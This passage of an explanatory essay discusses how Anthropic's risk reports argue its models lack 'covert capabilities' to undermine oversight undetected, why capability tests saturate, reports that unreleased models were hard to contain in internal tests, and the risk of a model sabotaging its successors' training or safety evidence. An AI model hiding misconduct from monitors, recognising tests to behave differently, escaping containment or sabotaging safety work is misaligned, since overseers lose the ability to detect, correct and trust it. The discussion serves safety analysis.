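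Anthropic has also begun to assess different parts of secrecy separately. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, from April, has separate sections on reasoning that people can't read, on keeping secrets, and on acting carefully and decisively. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argues that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight without getting caught. Much of the rest of the report's argument depends on this claim. Monitors have found no catastrophic scheme, which is good evidence that there isn't one if the models can't hide misconduct well, but much weaker evidence if they can. The report lists the possibilities that models have more of this ability than Anthropic believes, that it could increase suddenly in larger models, and that models recognise tests more often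 than the company thinks.

Capability tests are becoming less informative as models improve. Axios reports that Anthropic is less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model called Model 2, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". When a model gets nearly full marks, the test can't show how much further its abilities go. A developer can write harder tests, but then has to work out again what a given score would mean in the real world.

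### Models that outsiders can't test

Public tests can also be out of date because the strongest models aren't public. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They say unreleased models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want companies to stop training new models.

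These sources are anonymous, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a journalist. But nobody disputes that some unreleased models are stronger than the public ones. An unreleased version of Claude produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. So an outsider who shows that the best public model can't do something hasn't shown that no AI can.

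Keeping a model inside the company prevents outsiders from misusing it, but it may help a model that seeks power. According to Anthropic's policy, the danger of sabotage is for now greatest inside the major AI companies, where a model might influence how its successors are trained and what evidence people use to judge its safety.

Defenders of the inability argument can reply that this is a reason to give outsiders access to unreleased models, since the tests would work just as well on them. Anthropic's policy already requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses certain risks significantly greater than those the company has already analysed in public. But Anthropic itself decides when a model meets that description and may remove sensitive details before publishing.

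It also matters what a company does once it can no longer argue that its model is unable to do harm. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of danger. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with one that separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own, because less careful competitors would go ahead anyway. It still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and can't make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained.
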